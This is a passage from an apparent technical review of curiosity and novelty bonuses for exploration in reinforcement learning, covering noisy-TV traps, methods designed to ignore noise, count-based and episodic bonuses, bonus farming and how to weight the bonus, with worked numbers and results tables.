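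Le and colleagues compared their own method with RND using training settings tuned for RND, which should have favoured RND if anything. Their explanation for the result is that the target is a complicated nonlinear function, so the predictor needs a great many noise images before it can copy the target on new ones.

The experiment doesn't show how much of RND's shortfall came from the static, because it had no version of the maze without the noise. PPO did well without any bonus, so this maze was not a hard exploration problem, and a bonus can distract an agent from such a task even without a television. The watching counts are better evidence than the shortfall that the static attracted the agent.

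### How to recognise it in training logs

When an agent is stuck on noise, its bonus stays high but it stops reaching new states. In healthy exploration, a high bonus comes from reaching new states, so the number of states visited should still be increasing. The agent that moved back and forth between two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* kept making large prediction errors without finding new rooms.

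The count of visited states has to exclude noise. If the log counts distinct images, every burst of static looks like a new state, and coverage seems to grow without limit. Counting positions or rooms is safer, if the simulator provides them. Tracking both images and positions can make the problem especially clear, because if the number of distinct images keeps rising while the number of positions stays flat, the agent is probably watching something change instead of moving on.

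The bonus must also be the raw prediction error if it is to shrink as the error does. Many implementations, including RND, divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread before adding it to the task reward, so it can remain substantial even after the error has become small.

The task return is less useful because it can stay at zero whether the agent is stuck on noise or hasn't found the goal yet. Action counts help more, especially when one of the agent's actions triggers the noise. If an action takes up a growing share of the agent's time without helping it progress, as watching or firing at walls does, that action is the first to examine.

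In a simulator that can save and restore its state, the designer can test whether a persistent bonus comes from noise. They return the agent to the state where the bonus persists many times, repeat the same action, and compare the results. If the results vary and the model's average squared error is close to their variance, the model has learned what it can and the remaining error is due to noise. If the result is always the same and the error is still high, the model is failing to learn something predictable, and a better model may be enough to end the bonus.

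## Bonuses built to ignore noise, and where they fail

A noise-resistant bonus has to reward only the part of a prediction error that more data would remove. An agent in training has to estimate that part from ordinary experience, because it can't replay one moment many times to find out whether an error is noise, as a designer with a simulator can.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber's remedy of 1991 was to reward improvement in the forecasts. In the simplest version, as Bhaskara and Wang restate it, the model makes one training step on what it has just observed, and the bonus is the resulting drop in its error on that same observation:

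r_bonus = error before the step − error after the step

This bonus can still reward noise. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for the pixel decided by a fair coin, and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each outcome. If the pixel turns out white, the prediction moves to 0.55 and the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, which gives a bonus of 0.0475. If the next flip is black, the prediction moves to 0.495 and the bonus is 0.0575. The bonus is positive every time, although the model has learned nothing about the coin. With this learning rule, the bonus is always 19% of the error before the update, so it ranks places in the same order as the raw error.

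The problem is testing the model on the observation it has just trained on. On new flips, moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.55 would have raised the average error from 0.25 to 0.2525. Smaller training steps shrink the unearned bonus but don't remove it.

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method that Hou and colleagues propose, avoids this by comparing errors on observations that the model has not yet trained on. It updates the world model only every N steps. A second network, the error model g, learns from a queue of recorded errors how large an error the previous version of the world model would be expected to make after a given observation o and action a. The bonus is the difference between that estimate and the current model's error:

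r_bonus(t) = g(o_t, a_t) − log(mean squared error at step t)

The error model also works in logarithms. For the coin, both terms settle at log 0.25, so the bonus is zero. If the error on a predictable pixel has halved since the last update, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. Halving a tiny error earns the same bonus as halving a large one, which could keep an agent busy with details.

Hou and colleagues took the idea for the bonus from evidence that people track their own learning progress. They prove that under Gaussian noise the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Under a further condition, the bonus is also zero exactly when the gain is zero. The lower bound doesn't show that the bonus is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, as they call it, because the larger of two bonuses could still go with the smaller gain.

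The experiments support the claim of noise resistance more strongly than the claim of better exploration. In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions and no task reward, LPM covered the most positions when one wall flickered with random pixels (1,434) and when an idle action showed a random photograph (1,340). The paper says LPM also led without noise, but its figures show 1,276 positions for a rival method and imply about 1,269 for LPM.

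When LPM's bonus was added to the score in three Atari games, an action that produced noise reduced its performance by less than 5% in each. Ali Taïga and colleagues count one of these games, *Space Invaders*, as easy, and they found that ε-greedy alone beat every bonus in another, *Up 'n Down*. So these results show resistance to distraction more than skill at finding rare rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, LPM started scoring within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

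Unlike a bonus for raw error, a bonus for progress starts at zero in a room the agent has never entered, because neither version of the model has learned anything about that room. The agent has to get there by some other means and stay long enough for the model to start improving.

### Subtracting the noise the agent expects

Another repair is to predict the noise and deduct it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, gave the world model two outputs for every pixel: a prediction p of its value y, and an estimate v of how much that value varies by chance. They call agents with this bonus aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs). The bonus is

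r_bonus = (y − p)² − k·v, summed over pixels,

where k sets how much of the estimated noise to deduct. The model learns both outputs by minimising

(y − p)²/v + b·log v

Raising v shrinks the first term by treating the model's errors as noise, but it also increases the second term. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = (average squared error)/b. For the coin pixel with b = 1, v settles at 0.25 and the average bonus at k = 1 is zero.

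The same algebra shows a weakness, which is that the estimate v tracks the model's whole average error, including the part due to what the model hasn't learned yet. If the model is slow to learn something predictable, v can match the error before the model has finished learning, and the bonus disappears too soon. Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that the subtraction isn't guaranteed to remove exactly the noise, and that noise estimates are least reliable in the unfamiliar states an exploring agent visits.

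In small grid worlds of four and six rooms, an otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error explored far less once it had this action, while the AMA agent was almost unaffected. AMA also held up best in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where the agents trained on the bonus alone and an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs.

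Mavor-Parker and colleagues write that some of the rival methods were "previously thought to be immune to agent-induced randomness". RND failed in the grid worlds and in both games. An ensemble of models, which rewards disagreement between their predictions, resisted the noise in the grid worlds but not in the games, and in *Mario* it did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. The researchers attribute both methods' failures to noise sources that can produce a very large number of different observations.

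AMA's success depended on b. In the grid worlds, an agent with b = 0.1 found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. At b = 1, it found 85 without the noise and 5 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues could tune their settings on versions of each environment with and without noise, but a designer who doesn't know where the noise is can't make that comparison. Without added noise, RND and ICM also explored the two games better than AMA, which predicts raw pixels.

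*Bank Heist*, an Atari game about robbing banks in a maze, has built-in noise. Each time the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places, and the explosions of the dynamite the player can drop are hard to predict. An agent with ICM learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that this agent's score rose as it covered less of the maze, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. With the noise subtracted, the agent explored more and scored less, so a high score is poor evidence that an agent has escaped a noise trap.

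### A critic that learns the noise level

Bhaskara and Wang's Curiosity-Critic, from 2026, also subtracts an estimate of the noise, but derives the estimate from a different goal. Suppose the agent should improve its model on everything it has seen so far. After each training step, the ideal reward would be the total drop in error over all past observations, which is far too expensive to compute. Without discounting, however, the sum simplifies. An observation made at step t contributes its improvement from t to t + 1, then from t + 1 to t + 2, and so on to the end of training. The intermediate errors cancel, leaving

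error at step t − error at the end of training

The agent can measure the first term immediately. It doesn't know the second, which is the noise level for a model that has learned all it can. A prediction-error bonus in effect sets this level to zero, while the one-step bonus approximates it with the error just after the latest training step.

Bhaskara and Wang see two problems with that stand-in. It rests on a single observation, so it jumps about from visit to visit, and it only comes close to the final error once the model has almost finished learning. They therefore train another network, the critic, to predict the error that remains after a training step, and use its prediction as the baseline:

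r_bonus(t) = error before the step − critic's estimate for this state and action

The critic averages over many visits and over similar states. Its task is also easier than the world model's, because it learns how hard an observation is to predict rather than the observation itself.

The test used a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half had its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and neighbouring cells had similar patterns. In the right half, a new coin flip set each of a cell's 200 pixels on every visit. The agent started in the random half, next to the border, and moved one cell at a time for 35,000 steps with no task reward. The table gives the model's final error on the fixed cells, averaged over five runs, and the share of time the agent spent in those cells late in training.

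| Bonus | Final error | Time among fixed cells |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step error reduction | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 43% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Critic, lookup table | 1.91 | 32% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
| True noise level given | 1.74 | 95% |

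With the prediction-error bonus, the agent moved into the random half and stayed there, and its model predicted the fixed cells no better than an untrained one. A random walk produced a far better model. One-step error reduction also did worse than the random walk on average, though individual runs overlapped. A single training step could greatly reduce the error on any cell, fixed or random, so the agent wandered between the halves.

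RND's performance depended heavily on its input. Every burst of coin flips registered as new when RND received the pixels. With only the agent's position as input, it behaved like a visit count that generalises between cells and did better than any other method without a critic.

The neural critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the world model learned the fixed patterns. The model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on the position and 34,400 for one-step reduction.

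Bhaskara and Wang attribute the ranking to where the agents spent their time, but that doesn't fit all of their numbers. The visit-count agent spent more time among the fixed cells than the random walker but ended with more than twice as much error. The agent with the lookup-table critic spent as little time there as the one-step agent but ended with much less error. The error must also depend on which fixed cells an agent visits and when.

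The critic can also treat errors caused by too little training as noise. Early in training, its noise estimate for the fixed cells rose because the errors it was learning from were still large. An estimate that is too low gets corrected, because the agent keeps coming back and the critic gets more data, but one that is too high reduces the bonus to zero and gives the agent no reason to return. In this experiment, 30% of the moves were random, which would have limited this problem.

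The random walk performed well because the grid had no walls and the fixed cells began next to the start. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge this, and they have not yet tested the critic on games or robots. The grid experiment also doesn't show how the bonus behaves when a task reward competes with it.

### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) separates noise from novelty by whether an outcome can be explained after it happens. A person who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but once they know the die showed a two, the rules of the game explain it completely. The loss gives them a reason to play again only if they still can't work out why they lost.

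Their method looks at the outcome before it judges the model. One network receives the old state, the action and the new state, and produces a list of numbers z that should contain only what chance contributed. A second network then reconstructs the new state from the old state, the action and z. The bonus has two parts:

r_bonus = (1/c)·(reconstruction error) + log[ P(z | state, action) / P(z) ]

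The constant c balances the two parts. Without the second part, z could be a copy of the new state, so every reconstruction would be perfect and the agent would never receive a curiosity bonus. The second part penalises any z that could have been guessed from the state and action. This lets z hold the result of a coin flip without penalty, because nothing in the state predicts it, but the reconstruction network has to learn where a wall is, because putting that in z would be penalised.

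Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough c, this bonus is never smaller than the gap between the model's forecast distribution and the true one, and that it falls to zero once learning is complete. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true dynamics. The working version replaces the second part with an estimate that can be too low, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to it.

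They added the hindsight method to BYOL-Explore, a strong agent whose bonus is its error in predicting learned features of the next image. In a small maze without task reward, an action that only added random pixels to the view immediately trapped the original agent. RND also did badly, while the hindsight agent explored as well as it did without noise. When both agents trained on the bonus alone in *Montezuma's Revenge* with randomly repeated actions, the hindsight agent found most of the rooms and the original agent found hardly any. Adding the game's points to the bonus helped the original agent only slightly. Without the repeated actions, the two agents did equally well.

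The evidence from ten hard Atari games is thinner, because Jarrett and colleagues ran their comparison only once per game. In *Bank Heist* they used the score to measure exploration, and the trapped agent scored poorly, the opposite of what Mavor-Parker and colleagues had seen in 2021. The method also adds two networks to the original agent, one that produces z and one that estimates the second part of the bonus.

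### Disagreement and information gain

Another way to distinguish what the models haven't learned from what is random is to train several of them from different random weights and use the variance of their predictions as the bonus. In a new room, their predictions differ, so the bonus is high. For the coin pixel, all their predictions approach 0.5, so the bonus approaches zero even though every model keeps making errors.

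The models need data to reach that agreement. If each has estimated the coin's average from its own n flips, the variance between them is 0.25/n. After 100 visits, this is 0.0025 for one pixel, but it adds up to almost 18 over the 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 image. A full screen of static can therefore keep attracting an agent for a long time, which fits what happened in *Mario*. The models can also agree too early. Jarrett and colleagues point out that they often settle on the same outputs while all of them are still wrong, and the bonus then vanishes. Training several large models also takes a lot of compute.

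Hou and colleagues compared this bonus with others on a simulated car in a valley. An extra control added noise by freezing the car and showing the agent random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The table gives the percentage of 100 position-speed regions that each agent visited, averaged over five runs. EDT and EME are bonuses based on distances between states.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
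|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM lost the least coverage to noise, but four other bonuses covered more when there was no noise. Under noise, its lead over the ensemble was small compared with the standard deviation across its own runs, which was 14.6 points. On these results, a designer who expects little noise would do better with the ensemble. AMA lost more than half of its coverage under noise, so it did not show the resistance it had shown in its inventors' tests.

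Disagreement is often used as a substitute for information gain, which is harder to compute. VIME (Houthooft et al., 2016) keeps a probability distribution over the weights of its world model and gives a bonus for how far each observation shifts that distribution, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Once the model has learned that a coin is fair, further flips no longer change the distribution, so the bonus is zero.

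Information gain also takes account of how clearly an observation answers a question, which disagreement doesn't. For a single measurement with Gaussian uncertainty, the gain in bits is

½ · log₂(1 + u/v)

where u is the variance due to ignorance and v the variance due to chance. With u = 1, a precise measurement (v = 0.01) yields about 3.3 bits, one with v = 1 yields half a bit, and a very noisy one (v = 100) yields 0.007 bits. Disagreement would be about 1 in all three cases.

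Measuring information gain about a model's weights requires a distribution over those weights. Hou and colleagues describe such methods as theoretically appealing but computationally demanding and hard to scale to images. MaxInfoRL, which Sukhija, Coros and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead estimates the gain from an ensemble and combines it with task reward in learners for continuous control. This makes information gain practical for larger problems, but the estimate then depends on how well the ensemble's disagreement reflects ignorance.

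### Learnable facts that don't matter

Even a bonus that measured information gain perfectly could distract the agent with information that is learnable but irrelevant to the task. Suppose the screen in the maze shows an endless encyclopaedia. Every page is fixed, so the model can learn it, and every new page contains something the model didn't know. The model's error on each page falls with training, the critic should not count it as noise, and models that haven't been trained on a page make different predictions about it. All the bonuses in this section can therefore keep rewarding the agent for reading, although nothing in the encyclopaedia helps it find the exit.

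Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, provide a way to say what is missing. They treat learning itself as a decision problem in which the agent's situation includes what it has found out as well as where it is. The value of a situation, measured in expected task reward, then splits into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical position is worth on its prior beliefs. The value of information is what the knowledge it has gathered adds to that. In their account a bonus helps when it corrects a learner's misjudgement of one of these parts, and can do harm when it doesn't. (They also describe a form of potential-based shaping that preserves the best learning behaviour.)

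In the maze, an agent at the last fork is better placed than one at the entrance even if both know equally little about the remaining choice. That is a difference in opportunity. Now suppose the agent at the last fork has one attempt left, thinks left and right equally likely, and finds a sign that shows the way. Its value is the improvement in the best available choice:

value of the sign = E[ best expected reward after reading ] − best expected reward now

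Ignoring discounting, the sign's value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and it carries one bit of information. An encyclopaedia page of 3,000 characters carries roughly 3,000 bits, at a common estimate of one bit per character of English, but its value is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 because the agent still has only an even chance of choosing correctly at the fork. An information-gain bonus would rate the page about 3,000 times higher than the sign.

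A bonus that ranked them correctly would have to measure how much an observation is likely to improve the agent's later decisions. This can't be determined from the page alone, because the same page would be very useful if the exit had a combination lock and the article gave the combination. The agent needs some prior idea of where task reward might come from and which facts are relevant to it. Even then, an exact calculation has to consider every course of action and everything the agent might learn along the way, which is feasible only in very small problems.

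The agent can't easily get this prior idea from the task reward either. A model that predicts only task reward would ignore the encyclopaedia, but until the first success it would correctly predict zero everywhere the agent has been, so it wouldn't help the agent decide where to look. Curiosity bonuses were appealing because nobody had to specify where the goal might be, but somebody has to supply part of that knowledge if the agent is to ignore useless facts before it first finds a reward.

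## How novelty bonuses run out, never run out, or get farmed

A novelty bonus needs only a record of where the agent has been, not a model of what happens next or an estimate of what the agent has learned. Its failures come from how that record distinguishes places and how long it lasts.

### Counting visits

The simplest record is a table of visits, which supports the 1/√n rule described earlier, here with a factor β:

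r_bonus(s) = β/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, and β sets the size of the bonus, as λ does in the mixed objective. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, 2016) chose β = 0.05 for Atari games after a rough search. With this β, the first visit to a state earns 0.05, the hundredth 0.005 and the ten-thousandth 0.0005. The total bonus from n visits to a state still keeps growing, and is about 2β√n. Ten thousand visits earn roughly 9.9, and forty thousand earn about 20.

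For screen images, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table with a density model, which gives every image a probability. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were a plain table with N sightings of this image among n in total, then ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

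N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If training on an image raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2. If the probability only rises to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model must already have been trained on many similar images for the probability to change so little.

In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing. It then grew in step with the real number of crossings, although the cars were in different places each time. It also rose a little while the chicken waited at the bottom, because the two situations look alike. Visits to one place can therefore reduce the bonus for a similar-looking one.

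The density model also has to learn more slowly as it sees more, a condition that *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) states. Suppose each observation moved the model's estimate of that observation's probability, ρ, a fixed 1% of the way toward 1. The pseudo-count would then be 99ρ, so an image that takes up 2% of the agent's time would have a pseudo-count of about 2 after both ten thousand and ten million frames, and its bonus would never fade.

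With the pseudo-count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 50 million frames. The bonus measured lifetime novelty (also called global novelty) because its record of what the agent had seen covered all of training. Other methods measure episodic novelty, using a record that is cleared at the start of each episode.

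### When the bonus runs out before the agent finds the reward

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes the bonus as a resource that the agent consumes, which can lead to a failure called detachment. In the paper's example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then happens to wander into the east maze and explores all of that. The other half of the west maze would still give a full bonus, but the agent has used up the bonus on the path back to it. After 10,000 visits, each cell on that path gives a bonus of only 0.0005. The agent's network has probably also overwritten what it learned about the route.

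A replay buffer, which stores past experience, could preserve the route, but it would probably have to be very large. Letting the bonus slowly grow back might only make the agent repeat the cycle.

Even an agent that knows the route back to the frontier may not get there, because it usually takes some random actions to find new states, and these can throw it off the route. Ecoffet and colleagues call this derailment. Suppose the route takes 100 exact moves and any random action spoils the attempt. If 5% of actions are random, the agent arrives in 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its attempts. If 1% are random, it arrives 37% of the time, but takes only one random action in a hundred steps once it is there. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes this trade-off, and adds that starting with many random actions and reducing them over training causes heavy derailment early on.

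Both explanations, detachment and derailment, began as hypotheses. Ecoffet and colleagues' algorithm, which stores promising states and returns to them before exploring further, scored almost four times the previous best in *Montezuma's Revenge* without game-specific knowledge. This result is consistent with both, but the algorithm also trained in a deterministic simulator that it could reset, so we can't tell from the gain how much either problem had lowered earlier agents' scores.

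When a bonus has run out, training logs show it close to zero while the task return is still zero and coverage has stopped growing. A map of recent visits helps identify detachment, in which the agent no longer enters a region that it once visited often but never finished exploring. In derailment, the agent keeps setting out for the farthest point it has reached but rarely gets there.

When the bonus runs out too soon because the record treats very different situations as the same, a finer representation restores it. This doesn't fix detachment, because a fully explored path gives no bonus no matter how finely the agent distinguishes situations. An episodic record makes the path rewarding again in each episode, but it gives as much bonus in the finished maze as in the unfinished one.

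### When every observation is new

The opposite failure occurs in MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on the dungeon game *NetHack*. Each observation contains a map, a text message and a list of statistics that includes the number of steps taken so far, so no two observations in an episode are the same. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examined how this affects NovelD. NovelD's bonus is the increase in RND error from one state to the next, but only if the agent hasn't seen the new state in the current episode. The step counter makes that condition true at every step, so it no longer filters anything, and NovelD failed completely.

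Outside games, a clock or moving trees in view of a household robot's camera would have the same effect, as would endless static on a screen.

Henaff and colleagues tried counting only part of each observation instead. NovelD did very well on nine navigation tasks when it counted positions, but it failed all seven tasks that required a skill, such as using a magical object. When it counted text messages, it did very well on the skill tasks and poorly on navigation. Both choices left the clock out of the count, but each assumed something about what progress looks like.

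Their own method, E3B, learns what to count. It turns each observation into a list of features φ and compares it with the features seen earlier in the episode:

r_bonus(s_t) = φ(s_t)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s_t), with C = Σ φ(s_i)φ(s_i)ᵀ + cI, summed over earlier steps i

I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant that makes C invertible. If every state had its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the bonus would be 1/(N + c), where N is the number of earlier visits in the episode. For other features, the bonus is large when φ points in a direction that earlier observations in the episode have hardly covered. For example, with two features and c = 0.1, if the agent has seen (1, 0) nine times, seeing it again gives a bonus of about 0.11, while seeing (0, 1) gives 10. A mixture, (0.71, 0.71), gives about 5, so partly familiar observations get an intermediate bonus.

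E3B, like ICM, learns its features by predicting the agent's last action, so they can leave out things the agent doesn't affect, such as the time on a clock. Across 16 MiniHack tasks, E3B did better than every other method tested, including the versions of NovelD with hand-picked features. It did significantly worse with random features, or when its record of visited states covered the agent's whole lifetime instead of one episode. Because E3B uses the same type of encoder as ICM, its features should also include noise that the agent triggers.

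A simple test for this failure is to make the agent stand still for a hundred steps. The bonus should fall if the record works. If nearly every step still counts as a first visit, some irrelevant detail is making the observations unique, and recomputing the counts with one part of the observation removed at a time will show which detail it is.

### When the same tour earns the bonus again

An episodic record is cleared at the end of each episode, so the agent can earn the same bonus again by taking the same route. Suppose reaching the exit of a maze gives a task reward of 1, and the agent can get there in 15 steps or by a 60-step tour through 60 different cells. Each cell gives a bonus of 0.05 on the first visit in an episode, and γ is 0.99. The short route is worth 0.86 in task reward and 0.69 in bonus, for a total of 1.55. The tour is worth 0.55 in task reward and 2.24 in bonus, for a total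 of 2.79. The agent should take the tour in every episode, no matter how long it has trained. If the bonus depended on lifetime counts instead, then after 10,000 visits per cell the totals would be 0.87 for the short route and 0.57 for the tour, so the agent should take the short route.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that both E3B and NovelD may change the optimal policy in this way. Lidayan and colleagues describe an alternative that applies potential-based shaping to the number of different states visited over all of training. Repeating a tour doesn't raise that number, so an agent can't farm the bonus.

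*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, the 2018 study in which an ICM agent kept firing at walls, also contains an example of farming. For comparison, the study included an agent called Grid Oracle, which knew its true position and received a bonus for each new cell it entered in an episode. In a task that required collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, Grid Oracle averaged 8.97, compared with 9.41 for PPO on task reward alone. Videos showed Grid Oracle sometimes running around too much and missing good objects. This loss was small compared with the gain from the same bonus where rewards were rare. In random mazes with the start well away from the goal, Grid Oracle averaged 54.3 and PPO 8.6.

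A lifetime record can also be farmed within a single episode. An agent that steps back and forth between two rarely visited cells collects a bonus at every step, and the square root makes that bonus fade slowly. According to the 2023 study by Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu discussed below, NovelD and an earlier method, RIDE, include episodic counts to prevent this.

Farming is easy to miss in logs because coverage within each episode looks excellent. When an agent is farming, the total number of distinct states visited during training stays flat while the bonus per episode stays high. Successful episodes may also get longer. Counting something that walking alone doesn't produce, such as a message that a door has opened, removes the reward for walking through the same states again.

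### A bonus only for places that are hard to reach

The main method in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* gives a bonus for observations that are many steps away from everything the agent remembers from the current episode. A network learns from pairs of observations whether they occurred close together or far apart in time. During an episode, it compares the current observation with up to 200 remembered ones and produces a familiarity score F between 0 and 1. The bonus is

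r_bonus = a·(b − F)

where a sets its size and b its sign. With b = 0.5, familiar places cost the agent something, which worked well when all episodes had the same length. If episodes can end early, such a penalty may encourage the agent to end them, and b = 1 worked better. The agent only remembers an observation if its bonus exceeds a threshold. Otherwise each step would be within easy reach of the one before, and the agent would never earn anything.

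Under this rule, a television with a fixed set of shows should soon stop attracting the agent because, as Savinov and Lillicrap explain, all the shows end up in memory.

To test this, the researchers filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random pictures. The agent had two minutes to reach a goal as often as possible in a random maze, earning a reward of 10 each time. In some versions, the picture changed only when the agent chose a special action. The table gives average task reward over 30 runs.

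| Agent | No television | 3 pictures, on action | 30 pictures, on action | Noise at every step | Noise on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 27.0 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| ICM | 23.8 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 26.2 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Reachability, network trained alongside the policy | 41.6 | 24.3 | 18.5 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
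| Grid Oracle | 56.7 | 37.7 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

The reachability agents did better than PPO and ICM in every version with a television, but the one whose network trained alongside the policy still lost between 32% and 56% of its reward. Some of that loss must have come from the television making the task harder, perhaps by hiding part of the view, and not from attraction to the screen. PPO had no bonus to collect and lost even more, and Grid Oracle, whose bonus didn't depend on the screen, still lost about a third.

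The method depends heavily on how well the network judges distance. When the researchers used a simple formula instead of the part that compares two observations, the agent earned less reward than PPO in mazes where the start was far from the goal (5.8 against 8.6). Training the network on an unrelated level, a single room with unchanging walls, lowered the reward to 0.8. Since the memory starts empty in each episode, the agent can still earn the bonus in every episode by taking a long tour of the same maze.

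### Which record suits which task

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared lifetime and episodic counts. The lifetime bonus was 1/√n, the episodic bonus was 1 for a first visit in the episode and 0 otherwise, and the combined bonus was their product. The table shows average reward over five runs. Agents without a bonus scored close to zero in all of these tasks.

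| Task | Maps | What the agent counts | Lifetime | Episodic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | One | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Rooms with lava walls | New each episode | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Rooms with lava walls | New each episode | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Key and locked room | New each episode | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In the corridors task, an episodic bonus can reward the agent equally for exploring any dead end. If there are ten corridors and the agent has time to cross only one per episode, the bonus gives it no reason to switch corridors, and its chance of settling on the right one is one in ten. A lifetime bonus fades in each corridor the agent has explored, so the agent moves on to the next.

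The lava rooms show the reverse when the agent counts positions. The top left corner may be empty on one map and contain the goal on the next, but a lifetime count still uses up the bonus for visiting it. The lifetime bonus scored 0.99 with one map, 0.59 with three, 0.23 with five and 0.02 with ten. Counting messages instead of positions brought the score back to 0.99 on endlessly changing maps, because "The door opens!" means progress on every map.

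Henaff and colleagues advise checking whether the same counted features are valuable in every episode. If they are, lifetime novelty works well. If their value changes from map to map, episodic novelty is better, provided each episode is long enough for the agent to explore most of the map.

When a designer can't tell, multiplying the two bonuses is the safer choice, and it works better than adding them. Suppose two cells are new in this episode, but one has had 100 lifetime visits and the other 10,000. Adding the bonuses gives 1.10 and 1.01, so the agent has little reason to prefer the rarer cell, while multiplying them gives 0.10 and 0.01, a tenfold difference. On the 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's raised the median score significantly, whereas adding them didn't meaningfully improve it. The product also shrinks as lifetime counts rise, so a repeated tour should gradually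 become less attractive.

The same pattern appeared with camera-like images, though with only three runs per method. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic homes where each episode takes place in a different building, E3B explored well while RND and ICM did poorly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is the same in every episode, RND did well and E3B poorly. The product came close to RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but in Habitat it did better than the lifetime bonuses without matching E3B.

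## Setting the weight of the bonus

Each bonus described so far is multiplied by a weight λ, and even a well-designed bonus can make an agent fail at its task if λ is wrong. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 1 for every step it stays in one place, and a goal 20 steps away gives a single task reward of 10. The path to the goal gives no bonus, and reaching the goal ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, staying forever is worth 100λ, and going to the goal is worth 10 × 0.99^20, or about 8.2. The best policy is therefore to stay once λ exceeds about 0.08.

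With γ = 0.999, the goal is worth about 9.8 and staying is worth 1,000λ, so the limit on λ falls by a factor of eight, to about 0.01. A designer might raise γ so that the agent plans further ahead, but leave λ at 0.05 because that value worked before. The best policy would then be never to go to the goal.

The best weight also depends on the learner. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports a search over several weights for two learners, IMPALA and DreamerV3. In the survival game *Crafter*, the best weight was 0.005 for IMPALA and 0.001 for DreamerV3, while in the grid worlds of MiniGrid it was 0.0025 for both. These values are rough because each weight had only one training run.

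In some tasks the weight does not change which policy is best. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* proves this for an idealised task in which the agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence of symbols. Each additional correct symbol increases the task reward and never reduces the bonus, so the two rewards never conflict. The weight may still affect how quickly an agent learns the best policy, which the proof does not cover.

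### Putting both rewards on a common scale

Prediction errors vary greatly in size between environments and during training, which makes it hard to find one λ that works everywhere. Burda and colleagues therefore divided the RND bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns, so that a given λ has roughly the same effect in different games.

But normalising can also stop a bonus from fading. Suppose the place in the example gives a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit instead of a constant 1. At γ = 0.99, an agent that arrives for the first time can expect about 16λ from staying, so the limit on λ is about 0.5. After 10,000 visits, it can expect only about 1λ, so the limit rises to about 8 and the distraction ends by itself. But if the code divides the bonus by a running estimate of its spread, which also shrinks, the bonus stays about as large as it was at the start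 and the distraction persists. How much of its original size the bonus keeps depends on how quickly the estimate discounts the larger bonuses from early in training.

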